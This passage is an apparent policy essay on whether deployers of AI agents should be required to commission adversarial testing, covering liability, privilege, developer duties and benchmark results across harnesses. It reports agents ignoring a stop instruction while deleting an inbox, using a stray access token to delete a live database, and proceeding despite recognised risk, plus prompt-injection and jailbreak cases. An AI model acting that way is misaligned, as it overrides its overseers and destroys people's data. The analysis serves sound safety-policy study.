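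Liu lists these factors without weights, and a regulator that averaged them could make a serious mistake. A coding agent that scored low on public exposure might drop a tier even though it could delete the customer database. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) addresses a similar problem in its index of release readiness, which combines scores out of 100 for behaviour under test, the quality of the agent's context, compliance and governance. The index uses a geometric mean, so scores of 95, 95, 95 and 20 give about 64, where an ordinary average would give 76. Certain faults, such as a breach of the limits on tool use, block release whatever the total. A testing law could likewise put any agent that can cause serious, irreversible harm in the top tier, whatever its other scores.

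Few people propose either version as a full legal duty. Lord Holmes's bill comes closest to covering every deployer, since its testing principle extends to any business that uses AI, but it does not specify adversarial tests. Bousetouane, who is affiliated with the company behind the index, wants firms to have evidence, partly from adversarial evaluation, before they release an agent, but the proposal does not include a legal requirement.

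Liu asks regulators to require "risk-tiered harness assurance" when public bodies buy agents and when authorities check that systems follow the rules. This would involve documenting the harness, running the whole agent in realistic conditions and checking where its plug-ins came from. Public buyers would also favour agents that staff can inspect, interrupt and eventually replace. None of this would oblige a deployer to commission adversarial testing. Liu also wants international organisations to support shared test environments and open harnesses for institutions that lack strong software teams. Requiring deployers to commission tests would make that help more urgent, because a small firm can have a high-risk agent but nobody able to test it.

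### Two failures and the tests that might have found them

The cryptocurrency exchange Binance lost $6.3 billion to thieves on 29 October 2026. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report. The attackers infected one engineer's computer in June through a tampered developer tool, and another engineer's in the autumn through a coding test for a fake job. On 20 October they used the second computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they ran a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers.

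The deployer's own configuration may have contributed to the theft. InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026) reports that He Yi, Binance's co-chief executive, linked the theft to overly broad access rights that the company granted when it introduced internal AI tools. Investigators had not yet established the final technical cause. Binance has promised to cover all customer losses, so the harm to outsiders is smaller than the $6.3 billion figure suggests, but some harm remains if the FBI is right that North Korea, which denies involvement, has the money.

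A library of hostile prompts would probably have missed this fault, because the attackers were already working from an engineer's computer. A threat-led test that started from a stolen laptop and tried to reach the wallets would have had a much better chance of finding it. But a careful review of the AI tool's permissions might have found it for less money. After the theft, Binance tested its staff with simulated phishing and similar tricks, and seven employees failed. That exercise addresses the fake interview, but not what the AI tool could do once an attacker was inside.

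A smaller incident involved no attacker. Liu describes an agent running in a harness called OpenClaw that kept deleting a security researcher's inbox after the researcher told it to stop. An agent can acknowledge such an instruction and carry on with the task anyway. A tester could look for this by giving the agent a copy of an inbox, having it start a bulk deletion and telling it to stop halfway. Preferably, the tester would repeat this many times, since the agent might obey on the first attempt. A test that covered only prompt injection would miss the fault. The researcher was both deployer and victim, so a duty justified by harm to outsiders would not obviously apply.

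### Requiring controls instead

If excessive permissions cause the harm, the law could require narrow permissions instead of testing. Under this principle, which security specialists call least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task needs. A limit enforced in code works even against attacks that no tester has thought of. The NCSC doubts that models can reliably distinguish instructions from data, which makes such limits look more dependable than a clean test report. In the insurer's case, a phone call before any change of bank details would probably have stopped the theft.

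The rule would be hard to write. The claims agent needs to update bank details, read mail and make payments, so the insurer could satisfy a general requirement of least privilege and still pay the thief. A specific rule about phone calls would prevent that theft but would not stop the agent from forwarding claim files. To cover every case, the regulator would have to predict how each firm's permissions might combine, which it lacks the knowledge to do. Controls can also fail to work as intended. Liu, who recommends least privilege and human approval for high-impact actions, says no single control is enough against prompt injection and that deployers should test their controls before relying on them.

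The objection is persuasive for simple agents and for dangers common enough to name in advance. In those cases, requiring a known safeguard costs less than paying testers to rediscover the need for it. For the claims agent, the law could require the phone call outright, and testers could look for attacks that the call would not stop.

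## The case for leaving testing voluntary

Most people who would leave testing voluntary agree that deployers should test their agents, but doubt that a law can make firms do it well. Few have argued this about deployers specifically, presumably because few legislators have proposed requiring them to test, so the argument usually appears within a wider position on AI regulation.

### Objections to a general rule

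One objection to a mandate is that deployers vary too much for a single rule. The CMA, the UK's competition and consumer regulator, rejects one-size-fits-all regulation of AI, according to the law firm Boyes Turner. It belongs to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), along with the UK's financial, data protection and communications regulators. The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* argues that regulation should enable innovation. Under the resulting approach, according to the law firm Ashurst, each regulator applies existing rules flexibly to its own sector. Frontier Model Forum members want security guidance to fit each actor and the parts of the system it controls. A mandate could still follow that principle, for example by requiring an insurer to test its agent's permissions, which it controls.

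Methods of attack also change faster than legislation. A law written in 2023 might have required testers to coax a chatbot into giving dangerous advice, which would not reveal the risk from editable bank details. A legislator could require a competent test without naming a method, but someone would still have to define "competent", and the EU's late technical standards show how long that can take. According to the law firm Wiggin, one lesson the DRCF drew from its consultation was that "speed is outpacing assurance". The DRCF suggests that firms could release new capabilities in stages and monitor them. The insurer, for example, could have staff approve every payment for a month, then let the agent pay up to €50 alone, and raise the limit to €500 only if nothing went wrong. This would catch ordinary mistakes cheaply, but a patient attacker could wait for the higher limit.

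Cost is a more serious objection for small firms, because testers have to learn how a system works before they can attack it, whatever the size of the firm. A test costing €50,000 (an invented figure) would take 5% of yearly revenue for a broker with sales of €1 million, but 0.005% for an insurer with sales of €1 billion. Firms that took part in a DRCF series on agents said that privacy rules already take a lot of time to navigate, and that start-ups and sole traders especially need clearer guidance. However, firms with few assets are also the least deterred by liability, so exempting them would remove the duty where its supporters most want it.

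A mandate could also change why firms test. An insurer that tests voluntarily wants to know whether its agent is safe, but under a mandate it may want only the certificate. If an overnight scan earns the same certificate as a month of skilled work, the scan is the obvious choice. The mandate would then weaken testing at firms that would otherwise have bought the better test. For firms that would have bought nothing, the scan is an improvement, unless managers take the certificate as proof of safety and give the agent more power.

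### Existing law and regulators' powers

Opponents of a mandate can point out that deployers are already responsible for what their agents do. On 30 October 2026 the four UK regulators in the DRCF published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act for individual users. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, summarises it as a reminder that the law still applies to agents, and especially to the firms that offer them to consumers. The insurer's claims agent works for the insurer, so it falls outside the statement's main subject.

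The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) treats a business as responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another firm designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. For a firm with a turnover of £1 billion, the fine could reach £100 million, which would justify an expensive test, even if no rule required one, if the firm thought a fine at all likely.

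The CMA calls testing "crucial" and warns that a firm may break the law if it neither trains its agent properly nor checks that its supplier has. But its examples, A/B testing (comparing two versions of a system) and unit testing (checking that one component gives the expected result), don't involve an attacker. The insurer could do both and still lose money to the forged notice in the plumber's invoice, and it is not obvious that being robbed this way would breach consumer law.

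Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, similarly refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors, according to Brinsa (2026, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*). Chesterman (2026, *They can book trips and manage work projects*) thinks the law can deal with many of the mistakes agents make, and that the harder questions begin when delegating to an agent means losing control of it. Rossini (2026, *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*) sees essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers. Victims who cannot recover damages from the developer are more likely to pursue the deployer, which gives the deployer more reason to test.

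Deployers also have their own property to protect, though that does not always make them careful enough. Brinsa describes an incident in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent working in a test environment ran into a credential problem, found a cloud access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's live database. The incident shows that a firm can miss a fault that threatens its own business, though a single case can't show how common such oversights are.

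Regulators can act faster when they rely on existing powers. The joint statement came out on 30 October. On 16 November the regulators sent ministers a letter setting out what they expect of firms that launch personal agents (DRCF, 2026). About a week later the financial regulator, the FCA, published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), with expectations for firms that develop or deploy agents in financial services. The EU, by contrast, adopted its AI Act in 2024 and will not apply the high-risk rules until December 2027.

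Yet the regulators' letter also suggests that cooperation has limits. In a passage Loosemore quotes, the regulators acknowledge that some firms came to them early, but add that engagement "has not been consistently early or open". Loosemore reads this as a warning to the big technology companies. A small broker that has just connected an agent to its email is even less likely to call a regulator.

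### Contracts, insurance and published guidance

A deployer may test because a business partner insists on it. The payment card industry shows that contracts can impose strong requirements without legislation. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) explains that a firm that suffers a breach of card data must let an industry-certified investigator examine it, and that the findings go to the industry's council. But this requirement applies after a breach, and it works because few shops can afford to stop taking cards. Household insurance customers have no comparable power over their insurer.

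Ordinary business partners get less information. Some contracts require a firm to tell its partners about a breach, but Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers commonly respond with brief spoken updates limited to the facts. A client that wanted useful evidence about the insurer's agent would therefore have to specify in the contract what the tester must attack and which parts of the report the client may read.

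Cyber insurers could charge lower premiums to firms that test, or refuse to cover firms that don't. Joey Melo, a red-team specialist at the security company CrowdStrike, told TechTarget that he expects insurers and regulators to increasingly require adversarial testing, a change that would benefit CrowdStrike. But to set a sensible discount, an insurer needs to know how much testing reduces losses. Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers routinely refuse to give insurers written accounts of breaches, and without those accounts an insurer cannot easily tell whether the customers that tested were any safer.

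Published guidance is free to read and easy to revise. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* covers the agencies' advice on securing agents and highlights narrow access, monitoring, phased deployment and human approval for high-risk actions. In *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026), the law firm Lewis Silkin draws similar advice from the DRCF's work, that agents should have access to data only on a need-to-know basis. Such guidance helps firms that already want to be careful but gives careless firms little reason to change.

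The decisive evidence would be the share of deployers that test their agents voluntarily. Spending is only an indirect guide. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) reports a survey of 300 enterprise leaders that the security company Arkose Labs carried out in February 2026. Of those surveyed, 97% expected a serious security or fraud incident involving an AI agent within a year, but on average 6% of security budgets went to the risk from agents. Arkose sells protection against automated fraud, so it gains from alarming results. The 6% may also be enough, since agents may be a small part of what a firm has to protect, and it is unclear how much of that money pays for testing.

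Only 26% of the same leaders were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident. If a firm can't prove this, an outside victim will usually find it even harder, which weakens the threat of lawsuits that a voluntary system relies on. The 35% average that Wang and colleagues gave the White House signatories for red-teaming is weak evidence about ordinary deployers.

### A safe harbour in Texas

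A safe harbour protects a firm from liability if it has followed a specified good practice. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, which applies to both developers and deployers, includes one for testing. A defendant cannot be liable under the law for a violation that it discovers through testing, "including adversarial testing or red-team testing". Firms that have not tested still get 60 days to cure a violation after the state's attorney general notifies them, so the safe harbour is most valuable for violations that cannot be cured, which each carry a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000.

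A firm needs records to benefit from the law. The attorney general can demand a system's performance metrics and "known limitations", and Best Lawyers, a legal publisher, warns that a company without documentation has no defence and must build one within 60 days. To that extent, the law rewards firms for looking for problems and recording what they find.

However, Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* notes that the law covers only a few listed harms. Several of its prohibitions also require intent, such as the intent to discriminate unlawfully. An insurer whose agent is tricked into paying a thief has no such intent and so does not violate those prohibitions, which means the safe harbour gives it no reason to test for prompt injection. The safe harbour also protects only against the attorney general's actions under this law, so a customer who sued the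 insurer on other grounds could still ask for the test report.

### The incentive not to look

In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through a process called discovery, so a claimant could obtain a test report that lists unrepaired faults.

Suppose a data leak would lead to damages of €10 million if a claimant sued and won, and that one leak in ten leads to a lawsuit. Suppose also that a claimant normally has a 30% chance of winning, but an 80% chance with a report showing that the firm knew of the fault. With these invented figures, the firm's expected damages depend on what it does about testing:

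| The firm's choice | Yearly chance of a leak | Claimant's chance of winning | Expected damages per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not test | 3% | 30% | €9,000 |
| Tests and repairs the faults | 2% | 30% | €6,000 |
| Tests and leaves the faults | 3% | 80% | €24,000 |

Testing and repairing cuts the firm's expected damages by €3,000, while testing without repairing raises them by €15,000. Neither amount is large compared with a €50,000 bill for the test and repairs, so the firm would need some other reason to test, such as its own losses from a leak. The example also shows that firms have most to fear from a report when they expect to learn of faults they cannot afford to fix.

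Schwarcz and colleagues looked for this effect in more than 60 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators. Most of the lawyers said that penetration-test reports and similar documents written before a breach are hard to keep out of court. Several tried to prevent unflattering reports. One told a security firm to leave a "terrible" assessment in draft, and another said that particularly negative reports never reached the client. The lawyers defended this by saying that security firms exaggerate dangers to win more work.

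Even so, most interviewees thought the danger of firms avoiding testing altogether was more theoretical than real, because the security benefits far outweighed the legal risk. This is the best evidence against the worry, but lawyers and investigators mostly meet firms that have hired them, and may never hear from one that decided not to test. The interviews also predate the spread of AI agents. A conventional penetration test often finds faults that a software update can fix, but prompt injection has no complete fix, so a report on an agent is more likely to list dangers that the firm cannot fully remove.

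Schwarcz and colleagues also point out that few cyber incidents lead to lawsuits, and few of those lawsuits reach discovery. This makes a damaging report less dangerous to the organisation that owns it. But it also makes liability a weaker reason to test, which weakens the argument that lawsuits can replace a mandate.

Firms try to keep reports confidential by involving lawyers. Attorney–client privilege protects communications seeking legal advice, and work-product immunity protects material prepared for an expected lawsuit. IAPP's *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* presents privilege as one way for companies that develop or incorporate AI models to protect red-team results. But courts look at why a firm commissioned the work. JD Supra's *Evaluating Stand-Alone Privilege for Cybersecurity Info* describes how the health insurer Premera had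 a security vendor start reporting to its lawyers after a breach. A court refused to treat all the later work as privileged because the vendor's task had not changed. Morrison Foerster's *Six Considerations to Preserve Privilege* describes a 2021 ruling that the law firm Clark Hill's breach report was not privileged because its real purpose was to obtain security expertise. A routine test of the claims agent, with no lawsuit in prospect, would have an even weaker case for protection.

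Secrecy can also defeat the purpose of a test. After breaches, some lawyers ask investigators to leave recommendations out of their reports, because the client might carry out only a few and then suffer an attack that one of the others would have stopped. Investigators told Schwarcz and colleagues that spoken advice gets distorted before it reaches the engineers, and that technical staff find it harder to get a budget for repairs without a written report.

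Kosseff, a law professor, has proposed a broad "cybersecurity privilege" that would cover work done before and after a breach. The Sedona Conference, a legal research group, suggested a more limited version in *Privilege and Protection in Cybersecurity* (2019), under which a claimant could still obtain a report by showing a substantial need for it and no other way to get the information. Schwarcz and colleagues oppose protecting work done before a breach because their interviews gave little sign that firms were avoiding such work. They also fear that firms would route ordinary logs and scans through consultants to hide them from claimants and regulators. Their own proposal, as Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022) describes it, would protect only the response to an incident, and they would pair it with a duty to disclose specific evidence about the breach.

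A deployer's adversarial test would therefore be protected under the Kosseff and Sedona proposals but not under the Schwarcz proposal. The Sedona protection might be weaker than it appears, because after an attack on the insurer's agent, the test report could be the only good record of what the insurer knew beforehand. A claimant could then argue convincingly that they have a substantial need to see it.

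## The case for placing the duty on model developers and harness vendors

Even if the law should require adversarial testing, deployers may be the wrong firms to pay for it. Thousands of them share a small number of models and harnesses, so it may make more sense for the developer or vendor to have each one tested once. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares ways a government could divide the work.

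### Three options for modified models

Williams and colleagues call a firm that trains a model an "upstream developer" and a firm that modifies someone else's model a "downstream developer". Fine-tuning a model and putting it in a harness both count as modification, and their examples also include prompting, which means steering a model through the text it receives. By that definition, the insurer would be a downstream developer even if it had never fine-tuned anything. The paper does not cover firms that use a model without modifying it. An insurer that bought a finished claims agent might be one of them, though it is unclear whether connecting the agent to a payment system would count as modification.

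The paper assumes that governments will regulate upstream developers anyway, and discusses what to do about the firms that modify their models. It gives three options, which a government could combine. One relies partly on tort law, the law on compensation for harm.

| Option | Benefits | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate downstream developers | The regulator can act directly against a risky modification, and firms know what they must do | There are many more firms to supervise, small ones may leave the market or ignore the rules, and some lack the access to find the risks |
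| Make upstream developers reduce the risks of modification | The regulator supervises few firms and builds on checks that several already make | The regulator may be unable to act against the modifier, developers may ban useful changes, and many controls fail on open-weight models |
| Clarify tort law or publish voluntary guidance | The regulatory regime stays small, and tort law can cover risks that nobody foresaw | Firms may ignore guidance, and victims may struggle to prove fault |

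The large number of firms is a serious obstacle to regulating them directly. Williams and colleagues note that the number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023.

They would therefore regulate a downstream developer only if its modifications had raised risk to an unacceptable level, or were likely enough to have done so, and if a duty on that firm would meaningfully reduce the risk beyond what upstream duties achieve. A duty on the insurer would clearly meet the second condition, because only the insurer can stop its agent from changing bank details. It is harder to say whether the agent's risk is "unacceptable", because the paper mainly covers dangers such as bioterrorism and cyberattacks, and a few stolen household claims look minor beside those.

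Their final recommendation focuses mostly on upstream developers. Governments should publish voluntary guidance for both upstream and downstream developers, and any rules for upstream developers should require them to consider how others might modify their models. Governments should then watch for harm from modified models before regulating downstream developers.

The paper sketches a narrow rule to adopt if that harm appears. It would cover a firm only if the original model was regulated and the firm had knowingly weakened its safeguards, or had other reasons to think the modification created unacceptable risk. The firm would have to register and show that it had kept the risk acceptable. The rule probably wouldn't cover the insurer, since connecting a payment tool leaves the model's own safeguards in place. The insurer's model might also be unregulated, if the regime covered only models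 above the EU's compute threshold.

Waiting for harm also has a weakness, because the regulator could miss the evidence. Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of harm by downstream developers "surprisingly scarce", and suggest this may be because harm is difficult to trace to a modification.

### Why developers may be better placed

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents and found that nearly all relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. A regulator could therefore reach the model inside most of these products by supervising three companies. All three have specialist staff, far more money than a small broker, and full access to their models. A developer that discovers that a forged notice in an invoice fools its model can retrain the model and supply the improved version to every customer, whereas an insurer that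 discovers the same problem can protect only itself.

Testing by developers and vendors could also be much cheaper. As a hypothetical example, if a thorough test of a model's resistance to prompt injection costs €1 million and 10,000 deployers use the model, the cost works out at €100 per deployer. If each deployer instead commissioned its own €50,000 test, the total would be €500 million, and many testers would rediscover the same weaknesses.

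Many experts also hold developers primarily responsible for addressing AI risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts over three rounds, letting them see one another's anonymous reasoning and revise their answers. The experts rated responsibility on a five-point scale, and the median for developers of general-purpose models was 4 or 5 for nearly all of 24 risks. But they were rating responsibility for addressing each risk, which is broader than responsibility for testing, and they also gave deployers moderate to high responsibility for many risks. The results therefore support a duty on developers more strongly than they support exempting deployers.

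A rule that covered only deployers could make agents less safe. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show this with a model in which a developer invests in safety first and a firm that adapts the developer's technology may then add more. Suppose the finished agent earns 4 for each unit of safety, the two firms split this equally, and a firm that adds *s* units pays *s*². These figures are invented, and the equal split is fixed for simplicity. Without regulation, each firm adds one unit, because adding more would cost it more than its share of the extra earnings. The agent's safety is 2, and each firm makes a profit of 2 × 2 − 1² = 3.

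Now suppose the law requires the deployer to bring the agent's safety to at least 1.8. The developer can contribute nothing and leave the deployer to supply all of it. The developer's profit rises to 2 × 1.8 = 3.6, while the deployer's falls to 2 × 1.8 − 1.8² = 0.36. The deployer complies because a small profit is better than none, and safety falls from 2 to 1.8. Laufer and colleagues find that suitable standards for both firms can prevent this drop in safety and leave both better off.

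Their model treats safety as a single quantity that either firm can supply, which is only partly true of agents. A developer can make its AI model harder to fool, but it cannot make the insurer phone customers before changing their bank details. Still, if the law held the insurer responsible for everything, the developer would have less reason to make its AI model safer.

The argument that one fix reaches every customer is also weaker for open-weight models, because the developer cannot update the copy on the insurer's servers. The developer's original test results may not hold for that copy either, since research cited by Williams and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can weaken a model's safety training.

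*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) raises the more general objection that general-purpose models have no shared purpose, so rules written for them tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Such rules would leave the insurer's permissions untested.

### One test for thousands of deployers

Much of the argument for placing the duty upstream also applies to harness vendors. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* describes how IBM researchers attacked two proprietary agent products in 2025. One was an assistant that read bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and suggested fixes. It could run only approved commands, but two of these had little-known features that could run unapproved ones. The researchers planted instructions in a bug report and took control of the environment where the agent ran,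 from which they could reach copies of other projects' code.

One test and one repair by the vendor would protect every customer from this fault. A customer's own testers might have found it too, since the researchers say that inside access only sped up their work. But those testers would have been attacking the vendor's servers, which the customer could not have repaired.

The other product let users build their own agents. It had few restrictions because the vendor assumed users would add safeguards before using their agents for real work. The researchers found security certificates in the environment, and data left over from earlier sessions that could leak from one user to another. No user could have fixed these problems by configuring an agent more carefully, so a duty on the vendor makes more sense here than a duty on each deployer.

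A vendor's test would still miss faults in a deployer's settings. The same researchers studied the OpenClaw harness, where permission lists apply at several levels and complicated rules decide which list prevails. A user can write a policy that passes an audit but permits something the user meant to forbid. Staufer and colleagues also found that platforms for building agents generally offer guardrails as optional modules, so a deployer could leave off guardrails that the vendor had switched on for its test.

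A vendor could try to test many configurations, but a harness with 20 optional tools, each on or off, has 2^20, or about a million. Testing every group of three tools would be more realistic, since there are only 1,140. One of those groups might be the combination of mail, bank details and payments that endangers the insurer, and the vendor could warn all its customers about it or block it by default. But the vendor would not know about the €500 limit or which changes the insurer's staff check. The choice of model matters too, because *HarnessRisk* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents, describes safety as a joint property of model and harness.

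Deployers would also need to see what vendors tested and what they found, because otherwise they cannot concentrate on what was left untested. HubSpot, which sells a platform for building business agents, had an outside firm carry out a penetration test, but Staufer and colleagues found no published methodology or results. They found no information about third-party testing for 23 of the 30 agents they examined, and only four had safety documents specific to the agent.

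It is also unclear who would have the duty when the harness is open-source. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue that the duty to assess a system should fall on whoever controls it and can foresee what it will do, which is often the party that assembles the harness. They point out that the AI Act has no clear category for this party. They are writing about measuring a system's ability to carry out cyberattacks, but the principle also applies to the insurer, which chooses its agent's tools and permissions.

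The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a product security law, already applies a version of this principle. As Riegler and colleagues explain, manufacturers that build other people's components, including free software, into their products must check those components and remain responsible for the security of the whole product. A company selling a claims agent built on an open-source harness could not simply blame the volunteers who wrote the harness for its security flaws.

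Industry guidance is vague about what harness vendors should do. The Frontier Model Forum brief asks model developers to keep working on defences against prompt injection, and deployers to restrict and monitor their agents. It describes the harness as a natural place for monitoring and enforcement, but its list of responsibilities defines harness providers without giving them any specific task.

### How other industries divide the duty

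Williams and colleagues compare AI with other industries in which one firm modifies or uses another's product. An aircraft, for example, needs a type certificate showing that its design is safe. A company adding new wingtips to a certified aircraft must obtain a supplemental certificate, which covers the new part and its effect on the whole aircraft. Minor changes face lighter rules, and a fundamental redesign may need a new type certificate.

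For agents, this would mean that the developer tests the model, the vendor tests the harness, and the insurer tests the effects of adding a payment tool. However, a company that certifies new wingtips can sell them to many airlines, while the insurer may be the only user of its configuration. It would often be cheaper for a vendor to test a standard claims set-up and for the insurer to test only its own changes.

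The comparison with generic drugs suits fine-tuning better. The US Food and Drug Administration requires a generic drug to have the same active ingredient, dosage form and strength as the original. A law could require the insurer to show that its fine-tuned model still meets the original's safety benchmarks. This might reveal that fine-tuning had made the model easier to fool, but not that the agent had too much power, because the original model had no access to bank details.

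Some chemical rules put more of the burden on suppliers. In the EU, sellers of certain chemicals that can be used to make bombs must verify that a buyer has a legitimate purpose and report suspicious orders. Similar vetting could keep a dangerous model from criminals, but it would not protect the insurer, an honest customer that criminals want to exploit. American rules on food additives offer a more useful precedent, since manufacturers must tell food producers how to use an additive safely. A harness vendor could likewise be required to warn deployers not to let an agent that reads outside mail make payments without review.

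### What a deployer can test through an API

Many deployers reach the model only through an API, a connection that sends text to the developer's servers and returns the model's reply. An insurer in this position can still test its whole agent by sending it thousands of forged invoices, recording every tool call and measuring how often the agent changes the wrong bank details. The insurer can then remove a permission, filter incoming mail, require human approval or switch to another model.

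An insurer that deploys an AI agent cannot inspect the model's parameters or training data, and it usually cannot retrain the model's basic safeguards. If one forged notice in 200 succeeds, the insurer may never learn why. The developer may also change the model after the test. Some developers' terms forbid attempts to get around a model's safety features, so a law that required deployers to test would also have to require developers to allow it.

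The developer would also have to give the insurer enough information to avoid repeating the developer's work. At a minimum, the insurer would need to know which version the developer tested, which attacks and harness it used, how often the attacks succeeded, and when the model changes. Riegler and colleagues add that developers should present measured capabilities as a lower bound, since someone with a better harness may get more out of the same model. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) describes a way to connect the developer's evidence with the insurer's, by making the developer's argument that its model is safe one part of a larger argument about the system that uses it.

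When a firm turns an AI system into a high-risk one, EU law requires the original provider to help the firm, including by sharing some of this information. *Regulating AI Agents* lists technical documentation and the system's known limitations and failure modes. The household claims agent is not high-risk, so its insurer would have to negotiate for the same information, and a small broker would have little bargaining power against a company with thousands of other customers.

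## Whether a model's safety results hold once it is put in a harness

If a model behaved equally safely in every harness, the developer's tests would largely cover the insurer's agent too, and deployers would gain little from testing. Several studies from 2026 tested this by keeping the model the same and changing the software around it. Safety results often failed to carry over, but the size of the change varied greatly. Some models behaved almost identically in every harness, and some harnesses made a model safer.

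### With and without a harness

The most direct comparison is to attack a model alone and then inside a harness. Lee, Sriram and Erichson did this in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), using four of OpenAI's GPT models and five harnesses built for scientific research. They used 50 requests for help in making a chemical more harmful, which a safe model should refuse. They counted an attack as successful on a request if at least one of three answers gave real help.

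One of their attacks was adaptive, meaning that software rewrote each request based on the model's earlier answers. It succeeded on 2% of requests against GPT-5.5 alone, but on 38% to 60% when the model ran in the five harnesses. For the newer GPT-6-Luna, the rate rose from 2% to between 8% and 30%.

The 2% figure probably makes GPT-5.5 look safer without a harness than it was. A much simpler attack, which reworded every request in the same way, succeeded on 26% of requests to the model without a harness, and a real attacker would use whichever attack worked better. Counting only the most successful attack in each case, the success rate against GPT-5.5 rises from 26% without a harness to between 52% and 60% in the harnesses, and the rate against GPT-6-Luna rises from 16% to between 18% and 30%. The harnesses still seem to weaken both models' safeguards, but by less than the results of the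 adaptive attack alone suggest.

Even without an attack, the share of requests GPT-5.2 helped with rose from 2% to 72% in a harness called DrugAgent, but stayed at 2% in another called STELLA. GPT-6-Luna's rate for plain requests did not rise in any of the five harnesses. One harness reduced the adaptive attack's success rate against GPT-5.2 from 56% to 36%.

Lee and colleagues could not identify what causes these changes. Switching off tools or memory in two of the harnesses changed the adaptive attack's success rate by at most six points, so those features are probably not the main explanation. The attacker here is also the agent's own user, whereas the insurer worries more about strangers who send the agent invoices. A model might refuse users less often without becoming any easier for strangers to fool.

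The main contrary result comes from a much larger experiment, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026). It put the same questions to six leading models, directly and through three harnesses, and scored 60,112 answers for bias, truthfulness, flattery and needless refusal. On average, two harnesses lowered the share of safe answers by only 0.8 percentage points. The third lowered it by 7.3 points, probably because it lost the multiple-choice options when it split questions into parts. The choice of harness explained 0.5% of the variation in results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark.

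These averages combine large changes in opposite directions. On the flattery questions, the third harness made Claude Opus 4.6 worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 better by 18.8, so the average is a poor guide for a deployer that runs only one model. Gringras therefore concludes that each configuration needs its own test. The experiment also had no attackers and no tools that could do damage, so it is weaker evidence about an agent that makes payments.

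### The same model in different harnesses

A developer or vendor could test the model inside a harness, but the results would help the insurer only if they held in the insurer's own harness. *HarnessRisk* tests whether results hold across harnesses, using 128 cases in a sandbox, an isolated environment with simulated services. In each case the agent has an ordinary task, such as making a payment, and comes across a hostile instruction in a file, message or web page.

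The study tested six models in three harnesses (OpenClaw, Hermes and Nanobot), in 14 pairings, and ran every case three times. The attack success rate, here the share of runs in which the attacker's goal was achieved, ranged from 12.6% to 80.9%. For GLM-5.2 it was 54.7% in OpenClaw, 23.8% in Hermes and 12.6% in Nanobot. The ranking of models also changed, with GLM-5.2 the safest of four models in Nanobot but MiniMax M3 the safest in the other two harnesses. An insurer that chose GLM-5.2 for its Nanobot results and then ran it in OpenClaw would have had a lower attack success rate with MiniMax M3, at 31.2%.

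An AI judge scored the runs, and it agreed with automatic checks of attack success in 89.7% of a sample of 360. Errors at that rate are unlikely to explain a gap of 42 points. But the harnesses differ in their instructions, tools and memory, so the comparison cannot show which difference matters. This is a serious limitation for an engineer trying to fix a harness, but less serious for a firm choosing between complete products.

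Some cases closely resemble the insurer's problem, in that the agent had authority to pay someone and the hostile text could change the recipient or amount of an otherwise legitimate payment. Identifying a risk did not reliably prevent the harm. MiniMax M3 in OpenClaw identified a security risk in 97.9% of runs, yet the attacker succeeded in almost a third of them.

*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses code rather than AI judges to check files, records and servers for harm after each run. It tested 11 models in five coding harnesses, including the commercial products Claude Code and Codex, with 51 combinations in all. Each of its 212 risky tasks has a harmless twin, and a task counts only if the agent completes the twin in all four attempts. This prevents an incompetent agent from looking safe. An attack counts as successful if harm occurs in any of four runs, which is a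 stricter standard for the agent than the per-run rate in *HarnessRisk*.

GLM-5.3 had a rate of 28.4% in Mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness, and 77.0% in Codex, although it completed 96.2% of the harmless twins in both. For each of the other ten models, the rates in the safest and least safe harnesses were less than 15 percentage points apart, and for seven of them less than 10. Rates varied far more between models than between harnesses. In Claude Code, for example, the rate was 20.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 95.5% for a small Qwen model. A deployer choosing among these models and harnesses would usually reduce its risk more by changing the model than by changing the harness.

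Feng and colleagues suggest that a harness's standing instructions explain some of the difference. Codex instructs its agent to keep going until the task is finished. In one run, the model Kimi K3 recognised that a requested change would expose sensitive data and considered pausing, but went ahead because it reasoned that the harness did not really allow it to stop and ask. In another run with the same harness, the model interpreted the instruction differently and stopped, so a single test could have found either result.

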